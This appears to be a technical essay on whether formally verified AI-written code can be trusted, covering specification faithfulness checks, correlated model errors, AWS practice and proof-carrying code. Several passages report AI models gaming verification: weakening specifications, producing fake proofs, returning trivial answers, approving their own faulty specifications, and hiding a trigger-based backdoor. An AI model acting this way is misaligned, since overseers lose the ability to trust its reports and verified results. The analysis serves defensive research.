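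AEGIS produced 11,533 candidate statements. The prover attempted 1,997 from a sample of 2,000. It proved 1,054, refuted none and left 943 unresolved after 30 minutes each. The sample excluded statements that were meant to be false and those that random testing had already refuted, so the experiment doesn't show how often the method exposes a mistake. On NTP4VC, an existing set of 600 verification tasks, the same prover refuted nine statements.

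The weak claim about `Max`, that its result is at least every element, would pass through AEGIS. The specification agent could offer it as a true statement, the prover would prove it, and the label would be correct. This is acceptable for a benchmark, because the label only means that the program has the stated property. It would matter more in training. Ganguly and colleagues suggest, but haven't tried, rewarding the specification agent when the outcome matches its intention, and a weak, true statement would earn that reward. The agent would also do better with narrow statements, since the prover proved 84.1% of those about edge cases and only 31.0% of those that were explicit contracts. AEGIS filters out trivial and vacuous statements, but it would not remove the claim about `Max`, which is neither.

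### Back into words

In this test, a model that hasn't seen the request describes the formal statement in ordinary language, and a person or another model compares the description with the request. An accurate description of the weak specification is "returns a number at least as large as every element". A careful reader would see that such a number need not be the maximum.

Two errors can hide the difference. The model may write "returns the maximum" because postconditions like this one usually appear in programs that do so, especially if the method is called `Max`. Whoever compares the descriptions may also treat them as equivalent. Giving the method a neutral name reduces the first risk.

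*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) uses a proof instead of comparing texts. A model formalizes the request, translates the result back into words, and formalizes those words again. A solver then checks whether the two formal versions are equivalent. In a separate automatic comparison of texts, rules that failed this check showed 1.4 to 2.5 times as much drift in meaning.

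On `Max`, however, the round trip will probably catch the weak postcondition only if the model describes it inaccurately. An accurate description will probably lead to a second formalization that is just as weak, so the check passes. If the model carelessly writes "returns the maximum", the second formalization will probably include the missing condition, and the check fails, as it should. The procedure tests whether the formal statement keeps its meaning when translated into natural language and back, which it can do even if the original formalization was wrong.

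### Equivalence to a reference

If a trusted specification already exists, a prover can try to show that the new one is equivalent to it. The weak postcondition, for example, is not equivalent to the repaired one, because only the weak one accepts 2 for the list [1]. If the prover finds neither a proof nor such a counterexample, it remains unknown whether the two specifications are equivalent.

Anyone with a trusted reference statement could use it directly, so the test is mainly useful for scoring benchmarks. It is more widely useful if the reference is a second attempt at the same request, but that attempt may also be wrong.

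*The Faithfulness Gap* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) replaces the full reference with a set of smaller claims called probes. A language model reads the request and writes some claims that should follow from a faithful formalization and others that should not. For `Max`, "the result is in the list" should follow from the postcondition, and a prover would find that it doesn't. The underlying theory also uses implications from a probe to the statement, because a statement that is too strong implies everything the correct one does.

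On Mohammad and Sheikh's benchmark of 2,183 pairs of informal and Lean statements, the method detected 89.6% of unfaithful statements and wrongly flagged 3.0% of faithful ones. A language model acting as judge detected 63.3% of the unfaithful statements. These figures may not carry over to other collections, since the probes target the same four types of error that the paper uses to classify unfaithful statements. Mohammad and Sheikh also report that checking types alone caught 41.2% of these errors, which is puzzling because they describe them as errors that leave a statement well typed.

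### A second model as reviewer

The easiest test is to show another model the request and the formal statement and ask whether they match. A current model would probably notice the gap in `Max`, which is a textbook example. Longer specifications are harder to check, and GPT-5.3-Codex approved some of its own faulty ones for the Codeforces problems.

False alarms become a larger problem as specification writers make fewer mistakes. Suppose a reviewer rejects 90% of faulty statements and 5% of faithful ones. If 30% of the statements are faulty, about 89% of its rejections are correct. If only 1% are faulty, about 15% are correct, even though the reviewer's error rates have not changed.

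In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in Lean translations. For one agent, people confirmed roughly four-fifths of the judge's rejections as real errors. For two stronger systems, a follow-up review by Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol classified only 4 of 54 rejections as translation errors. The researchers had compared that review with human labels, but it was still done by models.

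### Clover's combined checks

*Clover* (Sun, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) combines several of these tests, using GPT-4 and Dafny. It takes a program, its specification and a description in words, and checks that all three agree. Dafny verifies the program against the specification. For the other five checks, GPT-4 rebuilds one of the three items from another, and Clover compares the result with the original. It compares specifications by proof, programs by running them on five inputs, and descriptions by asking GPT-4.

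The researchers tested Clover on 60 textbook programs and 240 incorrect variants, four for each program. With up to ten runs of each check, it accepted 52 of the correct programs (87%) and none of the incorrect variants. One group of variants differed from the originals only in having a weaker specification, as in `Max`. The table shows how often each check rejected these variants and the correct originals.

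| Check | Correct originals rejected (of 60) | Weakened specifications rejected (of 60) |
|---|---|---|
| Verify the program against the specification | 0 | 0 |
| Rebuild the program from the specification | 3 | 16 |
| Rebuild the specification from the description | 7 | 60 |
| Rebuild the description from the specification | 0 | 13 |
| Rebuild the program from the description | 4 | 4 |
| Rebuild the description from the program | 0 | 0 |

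The most important check rebuilds the specification from the description. Without it, the others would have rejected at most 33 of the 60 weakened specifications (16 + 13 + 4), so at least 27 would have passed. The check is in effect an equivalence test against a reference specification written by a second author who sees only the description.

The other results fit what happens with `Max`. A model that reads "the result is at least as large as every element" will probably write an ordinary maximum program, which matches the original. Sun and colleagues report that GPT-4 often failed to notice when a description left something out, which is why translating back into words caught so few.

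Another test used 33 suitable programs from a different collection. Clover accepted 24, all of them correct, and rejected nine, six of them faulty. This supports the original result, but the programs were again small. *DafnyBench* later pointed out that Clover's own set contains only single-function programs, and that some of their specifications directly repeat the implementation. Clover also requires a description precise enough to determine one output for every input, and many real requests aren't that precise.

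### Separate authors from the same model

All six tests can fail if the author of the formal statement also controls the evidence.

| Test | Exposes the weak `Max`? | How the statement's author could influence it |
|---|---|---|
| Known outputs | If a wrong output exceeds the maximum | Choosing the cases |
| Broken programs | If one returns a number outside the list | Writing the original program or choosing the changes |
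| Proof of the negation | No, unless the tester adds a claim such as uniqueness | Choosing a weak statement that is true |
| Back into words | If both the description and the comparison are careful | Using suggestive names and comments |
| Equivalence to a reference | Yes, if the reference is right | Writing the reference |
| Second model | Probably | Using suggestive names, comments and explanations |

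In *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier*, the same model writes the specification and its test cases. The tests can catch a mistake in only one of them, because the two may then disagree, but they can't catch a misreading of the request that affects both.

Giving the tests to a separate agent prevents the author from choosing them, but the second agent is often a copy of the same model. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) makes the case against relying on this: an author and a reviewer from one model family share training data and blind spots, so the reviewer is closer to a second sample than to an independent check. The probability that a faulty statement gets through is

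P(author errs) × P(reviewer misses the error, given that the author made it).

If the author gets 10% of statements wrong and the reviewer misses 10% of those errors, one faulty statement gets through in every hundred statements written. If the reviewer misses 60% of the errors that this particular author makes, six get through, even if the reviewer misses only 10% of errors in general.

Keeping the agents' contexts separate may help. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) points out that a second agent can inherit the first one's misreading by looking at its code, explanation or tests. The paper leaves open whether separate contexts are enough or the agents must also be different models. AEGIS separates the specification agent from the prover, but the specification agent reads the program, so it could describe what the program does rather than what the problem asks for.

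Several studies have measured shared errors, but none directly measured how often a model misses errors when reviewing work by the same model. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) compared the inputs on which generated programs fail, using a score that is 0 when failures overlap as much as they would by chance. Programs by the same model tended to fail on the same inputs. Failures overlapped less between different models, but even the least similar pair scored 0.80. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined questions that two models both got wrong. On those questions, one pair of models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time. Choosing a reviewer model from a different company therefore doesn't guarantee that its errors will be independent of the author's.

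The study of programs found that stronger models' failures were less similar to those of other models, but the study of questions found that more accurate models agreed more when they were wrong. The studies used different tasks and measures, so neither establishes what would happen with formal specifications.

Voting among several attempts by one model can also fail when the attempts share an error. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the task was to find the largest position at which a list's element is smaller than the one before it, or return −1 if there is none. In 8 of 30 attempts, a model wrote the same faulty specification, which always allows −1 as an answer. Only 5 attempts were correct, so the faulty version won the vote.

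To make shared errors less likely, Dai and colleagues construct two small formal languages for each task. They design both to express the intended specification, but with formulas of different shapes, so the model can't repeat its first attempt. They accept a specification only if a solver proves the two versions equivalent. Their method raised the proportion of accepted specifications that were correct by 12.0% on one set of programming problems and 42.9% on another, compared with the best of three alternatives, which included voting and the round trip through words.

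The researchers found that these gains depended on the difference in shape, not merely on using two languages. The method can still accept a wrong specification if the model makes the same error in both languages, because the solver can then prove that the two versions are equivalent.

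## Whether verified code can be trusted without trusting its author

The claim that verified code needs no trust in its author rests on three premises:

1. The proof checker accepts only valid proofs.
2. The accepted proof is a proof of the statement on file.
3. The statement on file says what the user needs.

If all three premises are true, the program does what the user needs. None of them is about the author, so it shouldn't matter whether the program came from a colleague, a stranger or a language model trained to get proofs accepted. The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. The table sorts the failures from earlier sections by the premise they undermine.

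| Failure | Premise | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Bug in the checker, added axiom, `assume(false)` | 1 | A second check in a clean copy, with a list of permitted axioms |
| Edited theorem, redefined symbol | 2 | Comparison with a trusted copy of the statement |
| Loose postcondition, narrow or impossible precondition, mistranslation | 3 | Tests and human review |

Specification leakage attacks none of them, because a program that copies its answer from the specification is still correct.

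Software can check premises 1 and 2, which concern files and other software. Premise 3 concerns what a person needs, and here users usually still trust the author, because someone who hasn't studied a specification tends to assume that its author was trying to get it right.

A successful proof can be a reason to doubt premise 3. Suppose 10% of a system's specifications are too weak, and the system verifies a program for 90% of the weak ones but only 30% of the faithful ones. Out of 1,000 tasks, it verifies 90 programs against weak specifications and 270 against faithful ones. A quarter of the accepted programs then have weak specifications, even though none were weakened on purpose. If training also rewards acceptance, that share can grow, as it may have with Tan's Dafny models.

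### Who wrote the specifications at Amazon Web Services

Engineers at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business, began using formal specifications in 2011 to find subtle bugs before release, according to *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods*. A later survey, *Systems Correctness Practices at Amazon Web Services*, reports that developers now model their own designs in a language called P, and that a tool called PObserve compares logs from running systems with those models.

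The people building the software, or specialists working with them, wrote most of the specifications. For ShardStore, part of the S3 storage service, Amazon reports that experts in formal verification wrote the first specifications and that software engineers later took over. Developers had written 18% of the specifications by then.

Cedar, a language for access rules, is the best-documented case. Each Cedar policy permits or forbids some kind of request, and Cedar allows a request if at least one permit policy applies and no forbid policy does. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team wrote an executable model of the language in Lean to serve as the specification, then proved properties of the model. The production code is a separate program in Rust. Every day, the team runs both programs on millions of random inputs and looks for disagreements.

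Work on the proofs exposed four bugs in Cedar's validator, which checks policies for type errors. Random testing exposed 21 more bugs, ten of which were disagreements between the model and the Rust code. The published descriptions clearly attribute two of the ten to the Rust code and one to the model, which rejected the valid internet address `::`. The other seven entries record only that the model and the code differed. In one of these, they measured string length in different units, and the team eventually dropped the feature because it confused users.

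This is good evidence that comparing a specification with running code catches honest mistakes, including mistakes in the specification. But it works only when the two differ, so the test would have found nothing if the same team had chosen the same confusing unit in both.

The three premises leave unstated the assumption that the program in the proof is the program that runs. In Cedar, the Lean proofs cover the model, and only tests connect the model to the Rust code. Disselkoen and colleagues list nine bugs that the tests missed, including an error in the Rust implementation of Cedar's `in` operation.

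### A list of true properties that is too weak

The Cedar team proved four properties of how the model makes decisions:

- Cedar denies a request if any forbid policy applies.
- Cedar denies a request if no permit policy applies.
- If Cedar allows a request, some permit policy applied.
- The order of the policies, and any duplicates, make no difference.

A program that denied every request would have all four properties. The third is the second stated the other way round, and none of the four requires Cedar to allow anything. This is not a flaw in Cedar, because Disselkoen and colleagues present the list as a complement to the executable model. The model contains the full decision rule, so an always-deny program's output would differ from the model's on any request that should be allowed. But a customer who reviewed only the list could easily take it for a complete specification.

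### What the AWS authors stood to gain

AWS also replaced the engine that decides whether to grant customers' requests to its services. *Formally Verified Cloud Scale Authorization* describes how the team built the new engine in Dafny and compiled it to Java. Before switching over, the team compared results on 10¹⁵ production samples to check that the specification matched the system's behaviour.

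That comparison tested premise 3 unusually well, because customers already depended on the existing system and its behaviour largely defined what they needed. A new program usually has no predecessor to compare it with.

The authors also had good reasons to get the specification right. In *Trillions of Formally Verified Authorizations a day!*, Rungta (2024) says it was critical that the change not affect users. AWS (2024) credits the project with a 65% performance improvement and more confidence in later changes. A weak specification would have made the proof easier but put those benefits at risk. These are the company's own accounts, and they don't mention a reward for getting a proof accepted.

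The adversaries in the AWS survey are outsiders. For example, engineers proved key properties of the boundary between the host and a customer's virtual machine in Firecracker, the software that runs these machines. The properties hold whatever the untrusted machine attempts, but the proofs were not designed to protect anyone from the engineers who wrote the specifications.

A simple calculation shows why this matters. If a flaw affects a share ε of requests, then k independent tests all miss it with probability

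(1 − ε)ᵏ.

In *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*, Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues use this formula to show how easily tests miss rare bugs. With 10¹⁵ tests, however, a flaw that affected one request in a trillion would appear about 1,000 times, and the chance of missing it would be practically zero. But if an author made the program misbehave only when a request contained one secret 128-bit number, 10¹⁵ tests with random 128-bit numbers would almost certainly miss it. The author could also write the exception into the specification, and then the proof would succeed too.

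Real production samples aren't independent, so the numbers are only illustrative, but they do separate authors who make honest mistakes from authors who are rewarded for acceptance. The AWS record shows that careful engineers make mistakes in specifications and that large-scale comparison with running code finds many of them. None of the authors in that record was rewarded for acceptance, so it can't show how well the same methods would work against one who was. These methods would probably catch crude tricks such as always returning 0, if the author couldn't influence the tests.

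### Proof-carrying code

Another approach is to take the specification out of the author's hands. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, proposed this for operating systems that run programs from untrusted sources. Necula, in *Proof-Carrying Code*, gave a fuller account in 1997. It works as follows:

1. The user publishes a safety policy. It lists the permitted operations and what must be true before each one. It also fixes what the program may assume when it starts and must guarantee when it finishes.
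2. The producer writes a program and calculates a verification condition, a formula whose truth guarantees that the program obeys the policy. The producer proves the formula and sends the program with the proof.
3. The user's computer calculates the formula again from the program it received and checks that the proof establishes it.
4. If the check succeeds, the computer runs the program without further safety checks.

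The third step blocks specification weakening. The user's computer derives the statement from the user's own policy, so the producer has no chance to substitute an easier one. For example, if a program copies the contents of memory address a into register d and then continues, its verification condition is, slightly simplified:

readable(a) ∧ VC(rest of the program), with contents(a) in place of d

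The producer therefore has to prove that address a is readable before the program may read it. The producer writes the loop invariants but must prove that each holds when the loop starts and after every iteration, so a false invariant makes the proof fail.

Necula points out that tampering is either detectable or harmless. If a modified program and proof still pass the check, the new program also obeys the policy. The user has to trust only the proof checker and the policy.

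However, the policy covers only properties the user can state in advance. Necula's main example is an assembly program that adds up the integers in a list. The policy requires it to read only valid memory and to return an integer. A program that ignored the list and returned 0 would also pass, much like the one Tan's model wrote for Cowbell Packing. This is acceptable for Necula's purpose, because the user wants to know that the program can't corrupt the system. Checking whether it adds correctly would require a specification for that task.

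Necula also mentions that untrusted people could propose their own policies if they proved that the new policy implies the user's, for example that all type-safe code is memory-safe. Likewise, a changed theorem is harmless if it implies the original.

### Proof-carrying code today

The idea suits small programs that run inside an operating system. Necula's packet filters, which select network traffic, ran ten times faster than equivalent filters in the standard interpreted language because they were written in hand-tuned assembly. The proofs made it safe to run them inside the operating system. *Keel* (2026) describes a modern version for Linux kernel extensions, in which a program can supply a proof when Linux's usual analysis fails to recognize that it is safe. But the proofs can be a burden. According to *Keel*, an earlier project called ExoBPF shut down after its proofs turned out to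 be very large.

In *Vision Paper*, Kamran, Devanbu and Stanford (2024) adapted the approach to language models. The user chooses a safety property once, such as a ban on file paths that lead outside a folder, and the system turns it into preconditions on file operations. In their case study, GPT-4 wrote a Dafny method that adds a file name to a fixed folder path, and Dafny verified it on the first attempt.

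The user had fixed the preconditions of the file operations, but GPT-4 wrote the preconditions of its own method. One of them was:

```dafny
requires !has_dangerous_pattern(filename)
```

The method doesn't check the file name for dangerous patterns such as `..`. It assumes that the caller has already excluded them, so an unverified caller could still pass `../../etc/passwd`. Kamran and colleagues inspected the method by hand and confirmed that its preconditions did not contradict each other, but that doesn't show whether real callers will meet those preconditions. Necula's policy avoids the problem because the user also specifies what the program may assume when it starts.

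A fixed policy can also be incomplete. Kamran and colleagues cite work by Vanegue on "weird machines", in which a program obeys the policy but has harmful side effects the policy doesn't mention.

Two recent proposals apply the idea to AI agents. In *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026), the user fixes a policy and the agent must supply a certificate with each action the policy covers. *Beyond Natural Language* (2026) uses a similar arrangement for scientific claims. It lists things the checker does not establish, including whether the policy is suitable and whether the formal text matches the prose. Premise 3 must still be true, but the person responsible for it is now the one who would suffer if it were false.

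*AutoCedar* (2026) extends this to rules that differ from task to task. It calculates a formal target from reviewed material before a model writes any Cedar policy, and the target stays fixed while the model repairs its mistakes. The resulting policies were equivalent to the reference in 89% of 200 cases, compared with 66% when the same model wrote policies directly. On a separate benchmark that supplied the targets, the system met all 221 of them. This suggests that many of the errors in the first test came from deciding what the policy should say, although the two tests used different tasks.

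### Reviewing the specification instead of the code

For most software, no ready-made policy covers everything the user needs, so somebody has to judge a specification written for the task. The main reply to doubts about premise 3 is that people can manage this. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expects AI to make formal verification cheap enough for ordinary software. People could then ignore AI-written code, as they now ignore the machine code a compiler produces. He accepts that the challenge will move to the specification, but argues that writing one is much quicker than writing a proof by hand.

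When AI systems write the proofs, a specification should be compared with the code, because reviewing the code is the alternative to reviewing the specification. The benefit to a reviewer depends on how much shorter and clearer the specification is. Cedar's Lean model has 1,673 lines and its Rust production code has 15,693, so a reviewer would read about a ninth as much. The Rust total includes parts that the model leaves out, such as a 4,114-line parser. Without the parser, the model is about a seventh as long as the code.

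That is a real saving, but 1,673 lines is far more than the two-line postcondition of a sorting method. AWS has written that specifications are "often large and complex and need to be written by experts". The comparison with a compiler also assumes that the user wrote the input. Programmers can ignore machine code because they know what their source code says, but a user who approves an AI-written specification after a quick look can't be as sure what it says.

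*The Specification Spectrum* raises a more basic objection, which it calls specification inversion. Somebody must write a complete and flawless specification of a whole system before it can be proved correct. This is a strong objection to the claim that a program is correct in every respect, but it has less force against narrower claims. Proof-carrying code, for example, is useful even though its policies are incomplete, as long as the user knows what they omit.

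Even a short specification can be hard to read correctly. Amrollahi and colleagues formalized a bug in SymPy, a Python library for mathematics. The code was supposed to list the derangements of a list, which are rearrangements that leave no element in its original position. With other names, their specification for the filter that accepts or rejects candidates is:

```lean
∀ xs ys, accept xs ys = true →
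  ∀ pr ∈ xs.zip ys, pr.1 ≠ pr.2
```

The specification requires that if the filter accepts `ys` for the original list `xs`, the two lists differ at every position. Amrollahi and colleagues explain that a filter that rejects everything would also satisfy this specification, and that they chose it deliberately to separate the buggy code from the repaired code.

They also describe the specification as requiring anything the filter accepts to be a derangement, but it never requires `ys` to be a rearrangement of `xs`. The filter could therefore accept [7, 8] for the list [0, 1]. It could also accept the empty list, because Lean's `zip` stops at the end of the shorter list. The gap is harmless if the surrounding code supplies only rearrangements. Still, even though the specification is a single sentence, a reviewer would need to know how `zip` works to see the gap.

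Larger specifications contain more definitions to check, and even experts can miss mistakes, as they did in the corrected version of miniF2F. Tools can find some faults before human review. Tomb and Joshi's tool, for example, finds contradictory assumptions. But a reviewer still has to check whether the statement matches what was intended.

### Whether proof checking withstands an adversary

Amrollahi and colleagues, several of whom work at Stanford University, make the most direct case for relying on proofs. They argue that benchmarks for AI coding should require proofs as well as tests. They answer the objection that models will learn to game proofs too by arguing that gaming Lean requires either a bug in its kernel, which they consider rare, or a specification that doesn't capture what people intended. They consider only the second a realistic target. They also think specifications are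 easier to review than tests, because reviewers may disagree about whether a specification is right but not about what it literally says.

The opposing view is that interactive theorem proving isn't robust against a hostile author. Developers built proof assistants mainly for people who want their own proofs to be right, and the tools contain conveniences that such an author can abuse. ACL2 lets a file that declares a "trust tag" use code that bypasses the system's guarantees. Lean files can define new notation and run programs during compilation. Soundness bugs, which allow false statements to be proved, also turn up in mature systems such as Lean.

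The evidence from training supports this view for everyday use. The LongCat prover earned credit for fake proofs without exploiting a kernel bug. Amrollahi and colleagues may be right about the kernel, but a benchmark or company also relies on everything around it.

These attacks have fairly good technical defenses, though. If a tool such as comparator rechecks the proof in isolation, an attacker needs a flaw in the checking software itself, and developers can fix each such flaw for all users at once. Unfaithful specifications can't be fixed this way because each one is wrong in its own way. So the two sides disagree mostly about premises 1 and 2, and the Amrollahi position becomes much stronger once the checking is isolated.

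For premise 3, Amrollahi and colleagues rely on experts to review each specification when the benchmark is built. This is practical because many models will face the same task. If an expert spends two hours on a specification and laboratories use it to test 50 models, the review averages less than three minutes per test. When an AI system writes a new specification for every program, somebody has to review each one for a single program, and probably again whenever the requirements change.

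Faithful specifications can be hard to prove, which also creates pressure to accept weaker ones. Amrollahi and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write programs for the 189 tasks in Verina. Of these, 142 passed the tests, but the model could prove only 29 of them correct. The researchers think most of the others were probably correct too. Newer models may do much better, but a rule that allowed only verified code would have rejected about 80% of the programs that passed. A developer facing that rule, or a model rewarded under it, could get many more programs accepted by weakening the specifications.
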